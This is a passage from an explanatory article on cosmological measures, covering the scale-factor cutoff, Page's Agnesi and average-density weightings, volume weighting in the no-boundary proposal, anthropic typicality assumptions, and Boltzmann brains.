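On this clock, every region's volume grows by a factor of about 20 per unit of time, however fast the region expands by an ordinary clock. Rapid inflation only makes a region reach the cutoff sooner by the ordinary clock.

This almost removes the youngness paradox. A universe like ours grows by about 5% in length and 17% in volume between the ages of 13 and 13.7 billion years. The older pockets must have formed earlier by the corresponding amount of scale-factor time, during which the number of pockets also grows by about 17%. Pockets aged 13 billion years therefore outnumber those aged 13.7 billion by a factor of only about 1.17, instead of $\exp(10^{60})$.

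The same arithmetic explains why Page finds results close to those of volume averaging. Older pockets contain more volume but are scarcer, and the two effects cancel, so an observation's weight depends on its density. Page's own explanation is that in exponentially expanding space, most observations occur shortly before the cutoff, where the volume is fixed, so counting them is nearly the same as measuring their density.

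Boltzmann brains are harder to suppress than with a proper-time cutoff. De Simone and colleagues find that, in a vacuum like ours, the ratio of brains to ordinary observers is roughly the brains' formation rate divided by the vacuum's decay rate. Every vacuum that can produce brains must therefore decay faster than it produces them. For Page's one-kilogram brain, this allows a lifetime of up to about $e^{10^{42}}$ years, similar to the limit under volume averaging.

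The vacuum that decays most slowly has to meet a stricter condition, because it eventually fills almost all of space. Most pockets with ordinary observers descend from it through a rare jump to a vacuum of much higher energy. Brains in the slowest-decaying vacuum must form more slowly than these jumps occur. If that vacuum's energy is as low as ours, the jump rate is around $e^{-10^{122}}$, far below the usual estimates of the rate at which brains form. The vacuum is most likely to meet the condition if it can't support complex structures at all. Nobody knows whether the vacua allowed by string theory, perhaps $10^{500}$ of them, satisfy these conditions, and Page doubts that every one that matters would.

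Scale-factor time can also be defined in more than one way. Galaxies no longer expand with the rest of space, so the dust inside them stops thinning and scale-factor time nearly stops advancing there. De Simone and colleagues avoid this by using a smoothed version of the clock, though they admit that no way of smoothing looks more plausible than the others.

Page also objects that if the cutoff lies at a finite time, someone should explain why it lies there, and if it lies at infinity, it is unclear in what sense it is a cutoff. He also sees a problem with space that has zero or slightly negative energy. The imaginary dust may thin out very slowly or not at all there, so an enormous volume can escape the cutoff. In zero-energy space, most of the observers counted could then be Boltzmann brains, if brains can form there, which the physicist Edward Witten told Page he doubted. In negative-energy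 space, most could be ordinary observers who measure a negative cosmological constant, whereas we measure a positive one.

### Agnesi weighting

Page's alternative is to let the weight of later times fade gradually. He first averages over each slice, then multiplies by $1/(1+t^2)$, where t is the proper time since a starting slice such as the big bang, in Planck units. The unnormalised weight of observation $O_j$ is

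$$p_j = \sum_g p(g) \int \bar n_j(t)\, \frac{dt}{1+t^2},$$

where g labels the possible spacetimes, $p(g)$ is the quantum probability of each, and $\bar n_j(t)$ is the average density of the observation on the slice at time t. Page named the rule after the eighteenth-century mathematician Maria Gaetana Agnesi, because the curve $1/(1+x^2)$ is known as the witch of Agnesi.

The factor gives an infinite future a finite total weight. At late times it is almost exactly $1/t^2$, so the total weight of all times after $t_0$ is $1/t_0$. If $t_0$ is the present age of the universe, the whole future has only as much weight as another 13.7 billion years would have at today's value. Boltzmann brains, whose density stays near $e^{-10^{42}}$, therefore never outweigh ordinary observers. Unlike the scale-factor cutoff, this does not require any vacuum to decay at a particular rate.

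Page has to average over volume first because the factor is far too weak to offset exponential growth. Offsetting that growth under plain volume weighting would require a factor that shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the fastest-expanding vacuum, and such a factor would bring back the youngness paradox.

Agnesi weighting still mildly favors earlier observations. Page calculates the effect over the life of the solar system, which formed when the universe was about two-thirds of its present age and should end at roughly four-thirds of it. The age of the universe doubles in that time, which reduces the Agnesi factor by a factor of 4. The volume of space grows by a factor of 7.75, and averaging divides the weight by that factor too. An observation at the solar system's birth therefore has about 31 times the weight of one at its end. If observations occurred at a steady rate, half their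 total weight would fall in the first 18% of the solar system's life, and 85% would already be in the past.

Page considers this harmless, because intelligent life takes time to evolve and few observations occur early on. The preference could in principle be tested. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life may need several "hard steps", evolutionary changes so improbable that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If life needs n such steps, it will typically complete them a fraction $f = n/(n+1)$ of the way through the habitable period. We are about halfway through the Sun's life, which suggests one step. Page's weighting raises f to 0.85 and the estimate to about six. If the Earth has only a billion habitable years left, the weighting raises the estimate from five to about 16. Biologists cannot yet count the steps well enough to tell which figure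 is right.

### The 2014 average-density measures

Page called Agnesi weighting ad hoc, since no principle picks out that function of time. In 2014 he proposed two measures in which the history of observers determines when to stop counting. They use the average density of observations up to each time t, which is the number of observations made so far divided by the volume of spacetime so far. This average starts near zero, rises while stars warm inhabited planets, and later falls towards the tiny density of Boltzmann brains.

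The Maximal Average Density (MAD) measure uses the densities only up to the time when their average peaks. Page found it implausible to give no weight to anything later, so the Biased Average Density (BAD) measure uses a spread of stopping times, with more weight on times when the average is changing quickly. In a simple model, the probability of being a Boltzmann brain is about $2\epsilon$ under MAD and $4\epsilon$ under BAD, where $\epsilon$ might be $10^{-10^{42}}$.

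Page also considered averaging over the whole of spacetime, without a stopping time. In a universe that lasts forever, Boltzmann brains would then determine the average. Universes that end could outweigh the eternal ones, but the most heavily weighted observers in them would probably see a negative cosmological constant. MAD and BAD avoid both results, but Page still describes their rules as rather ad hoc. He jokingly gave Agnesi weighting the acronym UGLY and wrote that he was still looking for a good measure.

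### A fast-expanding parent

Page admits that the youngness paradox returns under volume averaging if our universe formed inside a parent that expands much faster. On a slice of constant proper time through the parent, pockets aged 13 billion years outnumber those aged 13.7 billion by the same factor of $\exp(10^{60})$ as before, and averaging does not change that ratio.

Page's later proposals do not remove this weakness. The Agnesi factor changes by only about 10% over 700 million years. MAD and BAD both stop counting at some proper time, and young pockets dominate the count if the parent has been inflating for long enough by then. The scale-factor cutoff does work for a fast-expanding parent, because its clock runs faster there, so in this case it no longer resembles volume averaging.

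Page therefore still has to assume that our universe formed more directly, and the quantum state would have to make this likely. De Simone and colleagues consider it an advantage of the scale-factor cutoff that its probabilities do not depend on how the universe began. Page thinks it implausible that probabilities depend only on the distant future, and wants the quantum state to matter as well.

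## Comparing universes of different sizes: volume weighting and observation selection

If the quantum state matters, a measure must also settle how much to count each of the possible universes that the state combines.

### Loons and bears in two universes

Page's example of loons and bears can be extended to volume averaging by giving each universe a volume. Suppose the quantum state again gives equal weight to two universes. The small one has a volume of 1 and contains nine sightings of a loon and one of a bear. The large one has a volume of 1,000 and contains 100 sightings of a loon and 900 of a bear. These are the only observations in either universe. What is the chance of seeing a loon?

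Volume weighting, or number averaging, adds up the sightings in both universes. Loons account for 109 of the 1,010 sightings, or 10.8%. Frequency averaging takes the fraction of loon sightings in each universe, 90% in the small one and 10% in the large one, and averages the two to get 50%. Volume averaging adds up densities. Loon sightings have a density of 9 in the small universe and 0.1 in the large one, while bear sightings have densities of 1 and 0.9. The chance of a loon is therefore 9.1/11, or 82.7%.

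| Rule | Weight of small universe : large universe | Chance of being in the large universe | Chance of seeing a loon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number averaging (volume weighting) | 1 : 100 | 99% | 10.8% |
| Frequency averaging | 1 : 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Volume averaging | 10 : 1 | 9% | 82.7% |

All three rules agree about what observers see within each universe. They disagree only about which universe we are probably in.

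Page sees no clear way to choose between number and frequency averaging, unless quantum states really collapse. In that case only one of the two universes exists, and frequency averaging looks natural because the universe is picked by chance and we are one of its observers. If both universes are real, it seems just as natural to count all the sightings together.

### More observers, or more observers per unit of space

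Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether our existence is evidence for a large population. Under the self-sampling assumption, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in some class. This gives no advantage to hypotheses with more observers, whereas the self-indication assumption favours a hypothesis, other things being equal, in proportion to the number of observers it implies.

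*Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius, 2016) compares the two using one of Bostrom's examples. A machine creates one person in cell 1 of a dungeon and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100; otherwise it stops. You wake up in a cell, know all this, and cannot see your cell's number. The self-sampling assumption gives heads a probability of 1/2, while adding the self-indication assumption raises it to 100/101. If you then learn that you are in cell 1, these figures fall to 1/101 and 1/2.

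Frequency averaging agrees with the self-sampling assumption, and number averaging agrees with the self-indication assumption. Volume averaging matches neither, because its answer depends on the size of the dungeon. If all 100 cells exist whichever way the coin lands, heads makes the density of people 100 times greater, and volume averaging gives heads a probability of 100/101. If the machine builds the extra cells only after heads, the density is the same either way, and the probability is 1/2.

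Bostrom's main objection to the self-indication assumption is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories that fit the evidence equally well. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because one theory implies a trillion times as many observers and so must be a trillion times more probable. Dorr and Arntzenius give a less fanciful version. Although nobody knows how easily intelligent life evolves, anyone who favours theories with more observers should already be confident, without any astronomical observations, that the average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems.

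Rewarding density leads to a similar problem. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik considers a rule that favours hypotheses on which observations like ours fill a larger share of the universe. If two theories predict exactly the same people, but one adds lifeless space that makes the universe $10^{100}$ times larger, the rule favours the smaller universe by a factor of $10^{100}$, although nobody in either universe would notice the difference. For the same reason, it strongly favours a universe that recollapses over one that expands and stays nearly empty forever. Tomasik later judged much of the essay's reasoning confused, but this objection does not depend on the parts in doubt.

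Page can avoid both objections when the universes belong to rival theories, because he makes each theory's probabilities add up to one before comparing theories. If one theory predicted only the small universe of loons and bears and another only the large one, all three rules would give the same likelihoods for seeing a loon, 90% and 10%, so neither theory would be favored for its number or density of observers.

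Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend a form of number averaging that weights each possible universe within a theory by how many observers it contains who believe exactly what we believe about ourselves and our surroundings. They deny that this commits them to the self-indication assumption, since a theory gets no higher prior probability for predicting more observers.

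However, the difference between one theory and two can be slight. Suppose a single theory says that a quantum event at the beginning decided, with equal chances, which of two sets of laws would hold. Number averaging then favours the laws that produce more observers, just as the presumptuous philosopher did. Dorr and Arntzenius reject this preference even when real chances are involved. They think we should start by giving heads and tails equal probability if a coin is fair.

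Azhar and colleagues reply that assuming we are typical maximises the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. They imagine a long list of universes generated according to the theory's probabilities, and pool the observers from all of them. But pooling already gives universes with more observers more influence over the result. If we instead calculated the success rate in each universe and then averaged those rates, frequency averaging would do as well in the dungeon as number averaging, because guessing heads and guessing tails would each have an expected success rate of one half.

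### Volume weighting in the no-boundary proposal

The choice of rule has a large effect on the no-boundary proposal, James Hartle and Stephen Hawking's theory of the universe's quantum state. The amplitude for a given three-dimensional space is a sum over smooth four-dimensional geometries whose only boundary is that space, so there is no initial edge where initial conditions must be specified. The amplitude's squared magnitude gives a probability.

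Hawking (2007) acknowledged in *Volume Weighting in the No Boundary Proposal* that the proposal's amplitude is largest when the inflaton starts at its lowest energy, which produces an empty universe. Among universes that do inflate, the proposal strongly favours those that inflate least. We should therefore expect the smallest amount of inflation compatible with our existence, which Hawking said would not produce the universe we observe.

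His remedy was to distinguish the probability of a whole universe from the probability of what one observer sees. We see only about one Hubble volume, a region roughly as large as light has had time to cross. If inflation stretches lengths by N factors of e, the number of such regions grows as $e^{3N}$, so Hawking proposed

$$P(\text{whole universe}) = |\Psi|^2, \qquad P(\text{Hubble volume}) = |\Psi|^2 e^{3N},$$

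where Ψ is the amplitude. Page had discussed the same kind of weighting in 1997, before he turned against it.

The extra factor is often too small. Consider again the simple model in which the inflaton's energy is proportional to the square of the field. In Hartle and Hertog (2009), in *Replication Regulates Volume Weighting in Quantum Cosmology*, the probability of a universe with N factors of e is approximately

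$$P(N) \propto \exp\left(\frac{3\pi}{2m^2N}\right),$$

where m is the inflaton's mass in Planck units. Take m to be $10^{-6}$, which is roughly realistic. The no-boundary state then favours 30 factors of e over 60 by about $e^{8\times10^{10}}$, while the larger universe's extra volume counts for only $e^{90}$.

With the volume factor $e^{3N}$ included, the total weight falls until N reaches about 1.25 million and rises after that. Hartle and Hertog let the field start at energy densities up to the Planck density, beyond which known physics fails. This allows N to reach $1.5\times10^{12}$, where the volume factor is $e^{4.5\times10^{12}}$. The quantum weight favors the smallest universes by a factor of only about $e^{3\times10^{12}}$, so the largest universes have the greatest total weight. If the model stopped being valid at a third of the Planck density, the smallest would have the greatest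 total weight instead.

Hawking thought that a small amount of inflation would still be overwhelmingly likely for energy curves of this general kind. He relied instead on universes that start at a maximum or a saddle point of the energy curve. The slope there is so gentle that raising the starting energy increases the volume by more than it reduces the amplitude. He found that this happens under the same condition as eternal inflation, although he derived the condition differently.

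### When copies limit the volume factor

Hartle and Hertog derive volume weighting from a more general rule. All we know for certain, they argue, is that our data occur at least once somewhere. Let $p_E$ be the probability that they occur in any one Hubble volume, and let $N_h$ be the number of such volumes. Each possible universe then gets its quantum probability multiplied by

$$1-(1-p_E)^{N_h}.$$

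If our data are so rare that the whole universe is unlikely to contain them, this factor is close to $p_E N_h$, and doubling the volume roughly doubles the weight. If $p_E$ is one in a million, universes with 1,000 and 2,000 Hubble volumes have factors of about 0.1% and 0.2%. But universes with 100 million and 200 million volumes both have factors of almost exactly 1, since each is nearly certain to contain our data. Even an infinite universe has a factor of 1, so the total stays finite.

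Volume weighting is therefore valid only while copies of our data are unlikely. In the simple inflation model, that requires $p_E$ to be far below $e^{-10^{12}}$. Hartle and Hertog show that this is easy to achieve with a commercial quantum random number generator. In a year, it produces a string with a probability of about $10^{-10^{13}}$, and our data are at least that improbable if they include the string.

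This makes predictions about the early universe depend on seemingly irrelevant details. Suppose our only data were a map of the background radiation, which takes about a million bits to describe and so has a probability of about $2^{-10^6}$. The volume factor would stop growing once N reached about 230,000, long before it could overcome the preference for small universes, so we should expect very little inflation. If we had also spent a year recording random numbers, we should expect an enormous amount of inflation. Dorr and Arntzenius similarly object that this general approach makes predictions depend crucially on details that should not matter.

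Volume averaging removes the factor $e^{3N}$. Once there has been enough inflation for galaxies to form, more inflation hardly changes the density of observations. The no-boundary state then favours the least inflation that allows observers.

The empty universe is a worse problem because its no-boundary weight is the exponential of its entropy, or roughly $e^{10^{122}}$ for space with our cosmological constant. Boltzmann brains there have a density of about $e^{-10^{42}}$, but multiplying by that factor barely reduces so large a weight. Averaging over volume would therefore not prevent Boltzmann brains from dominating.

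Page needs a different quantum state. When he proposed Agnesi weighting, he said that it fits our observations only with an appropriate state. His candidate is the Symmetric-Bounce model, in which the universe reaches a minimum size and looks the same forward and backward in time from that moment.

### Are we entitled to assume that we are typical?

Even Hawking did not apply volume weighting to every question. He thought it a mistake to assume that we live in the kind of vacuum with the highest volume-weighted probability. He wrote that this would be like saying that he should be Chinese because there are more Chinese people than British.

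Hartle and the physicist Mark Srednicki made a similar objection in *Are We Typical?* (2007). Suppose a theory predicts that a vast number of intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere. They argued that it would be unreasonable to reject the theory just because humans would then be untypical of intelligent life in the solar system. In their view, the theory should be judged by whether it predicts that our data occur at least once.

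Bousso and colleagues answer that this standard would make experimental science impossible. Suppose a theory gives some experimental result a probability of 1 in 1,000, and we get that result on the first try. With only one laboratory in the universe, this is strong evidence against the theory. With 10,000 laboratories, the chance that at least one gets the result is 99.995%, so our data would barely count against the theory. We could not interpret the experiment without knowing how many other laboratories exist, and building a second laboratory would make the results from both less informative.

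Page defends typicality for the same reason, which is that almost any result occurs somewhere in a very large universe. Hartle and Hertog avoid part of this difficulty by assuming that we are equally likely to be any of the copies of our data. That assumption gives probabilities for what we will see next, but our existing data still cannot distinguish between theories in which those data are almost certain to occur.

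Dorr and Arntzenius respond to the example of Jupiter by asking what the theory implies about the rest of the universe. If most observers live elsewhere, the inhabitants of Jupiter hardly affect how typical we are. But if almost all observers live on Jupiter, our being human counts against the theory.

They support this with an analogy. On one theory, human-like creatures usually have DNA with two base pairs, as ours does. On another, creatures with three or more base pairs are 10,000 times as common. If we had known both theories before we examined our DNA, finding two base pairs would have strongly favoured the first. Dorr and Arntzenius see no reason to treat our number of toes differently just because we have always known it, and they doubt that having a human body instead of a reptilian one differs in principle.

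To reason from typicality, we still have to decide who counts as an observer. If rocks counted, our not being rocks would be strong evidence that rocks are rare. Dorr and Arntzenius therefore allow degrees of observerhood and expect some cases to remain unclear. Azhar and colleagues avoid much of the problem by comparing us only with observers who share all our present beliefs.

### Testing the measure along with the theory

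Srednicki and Hartle later took a more flexible position. They proposed testing a physical theory together with each possible assumption about which copy we are, including the assumption that we are typical. Linde likewise treats the measure as part of the theory that we test against observations.

The example of the loons and bears shows how such a test works. Suppose we initially give each of the three rules a probability of 1/3. The overall chance of seeing a loon is then the average of 10.8%, 50% and 82.7%, or about 48%. If we see a loon, then by Bayes's theorem the probability of volume averaging rises to 58%, while that of frequency averaging rises to 35% and that of number averaging falls to 8%.

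This procedure needs a safeguard against measures designed to fit the answer, such as a rule that gives our exact observations a probability of one and everything else zero. Page (2014), in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology*, describes a trade-off between a theory's likelihood and its prior probability, which is higher for simpler theories. A rule with our observations written into it would be extremely complicated, so its prior would be tiny.

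Dorr and Arntzenius also average over several simple measures and give simpler ones more weight. But they doubt that there is any fact about which measure applies in nature. They take the weights to describe how a reasonable person would divide their confidence. A bad measure therefore does not discredit the cosmology it is applied to. The youngness paradox is a reason to drop the proper-time cutoff, but it would count against eternal inflation only if every comparably simple measure also made our observations extremely improbable.

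### Do Boltzmann brains count against a theory?

The main evidence against volume weighting is that it makes Boltzmann brains dominate. Dorr and Arntzenius think such evidence is legitimate. Suppose two theories are similar, but only one predicts a vast but finite number of brains after the stars have died. Almost all of those brains have brief and unpleasant experiences, so the experience of sitting in a comfortable room with a cup of tea strongly favours the theory without them. That theory might still deserve less confidence if it avoided the brains by an arbitrary assumption, but the more brains the other theory predicts, the harder it is for its simplicity to outweigh this evidence.

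In *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, Rovelli and Wolpert (2024) object that the usual argument that we are Boltzmann brains undermines itself. We learned the laws of physics from records of past experiments. If we are brains that have just formed by chance, those records are false, and we have no reason to believe the laws that predicted the brains.

This is a good reason not to conclude that we are Boltzmann brains, but Page's argument does not rely on that conclusion. He asks only how probable a theory makes orderly observations like ours, which does not require assuming that our records are false.

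Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) offer a more direct challenge from machine-learning theory. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, they argue that the prevalence of Boltzmann brains gives no reason to judge a cosmological model. If we initially treated every possible sequence of experiences as equally likely, an orderly past would give us no reason to expect an orderly future, even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. We therefore need an initial preference for certain patterns. They favour Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to patterns that a shorter computer program can produce. An observer who reasons this way will make ordinary predictions even in a universe known to be full of Boltzmann brains.

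That argument explains how to predict the future from an orderly past, but Page's test concerns how probable the orderly past was under a given theory. Avoiding the test would require giving orderly experiences more weight than their number alone would give them. That weighting would be a rival to volume weighting, so the argument does not successfully defend volume weighting.

Unequal counting also has problems. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine views on which we should not give equal probability to being each of the observers we might be. Such a bias helps answer the sceptical worry that we are Boltzmann brains, but they find that it leads to puzzles about two otherwise attractive principles: that our confidence in an event should match its known chance, and that our present beliefs should agree with those we expect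 to hold later.
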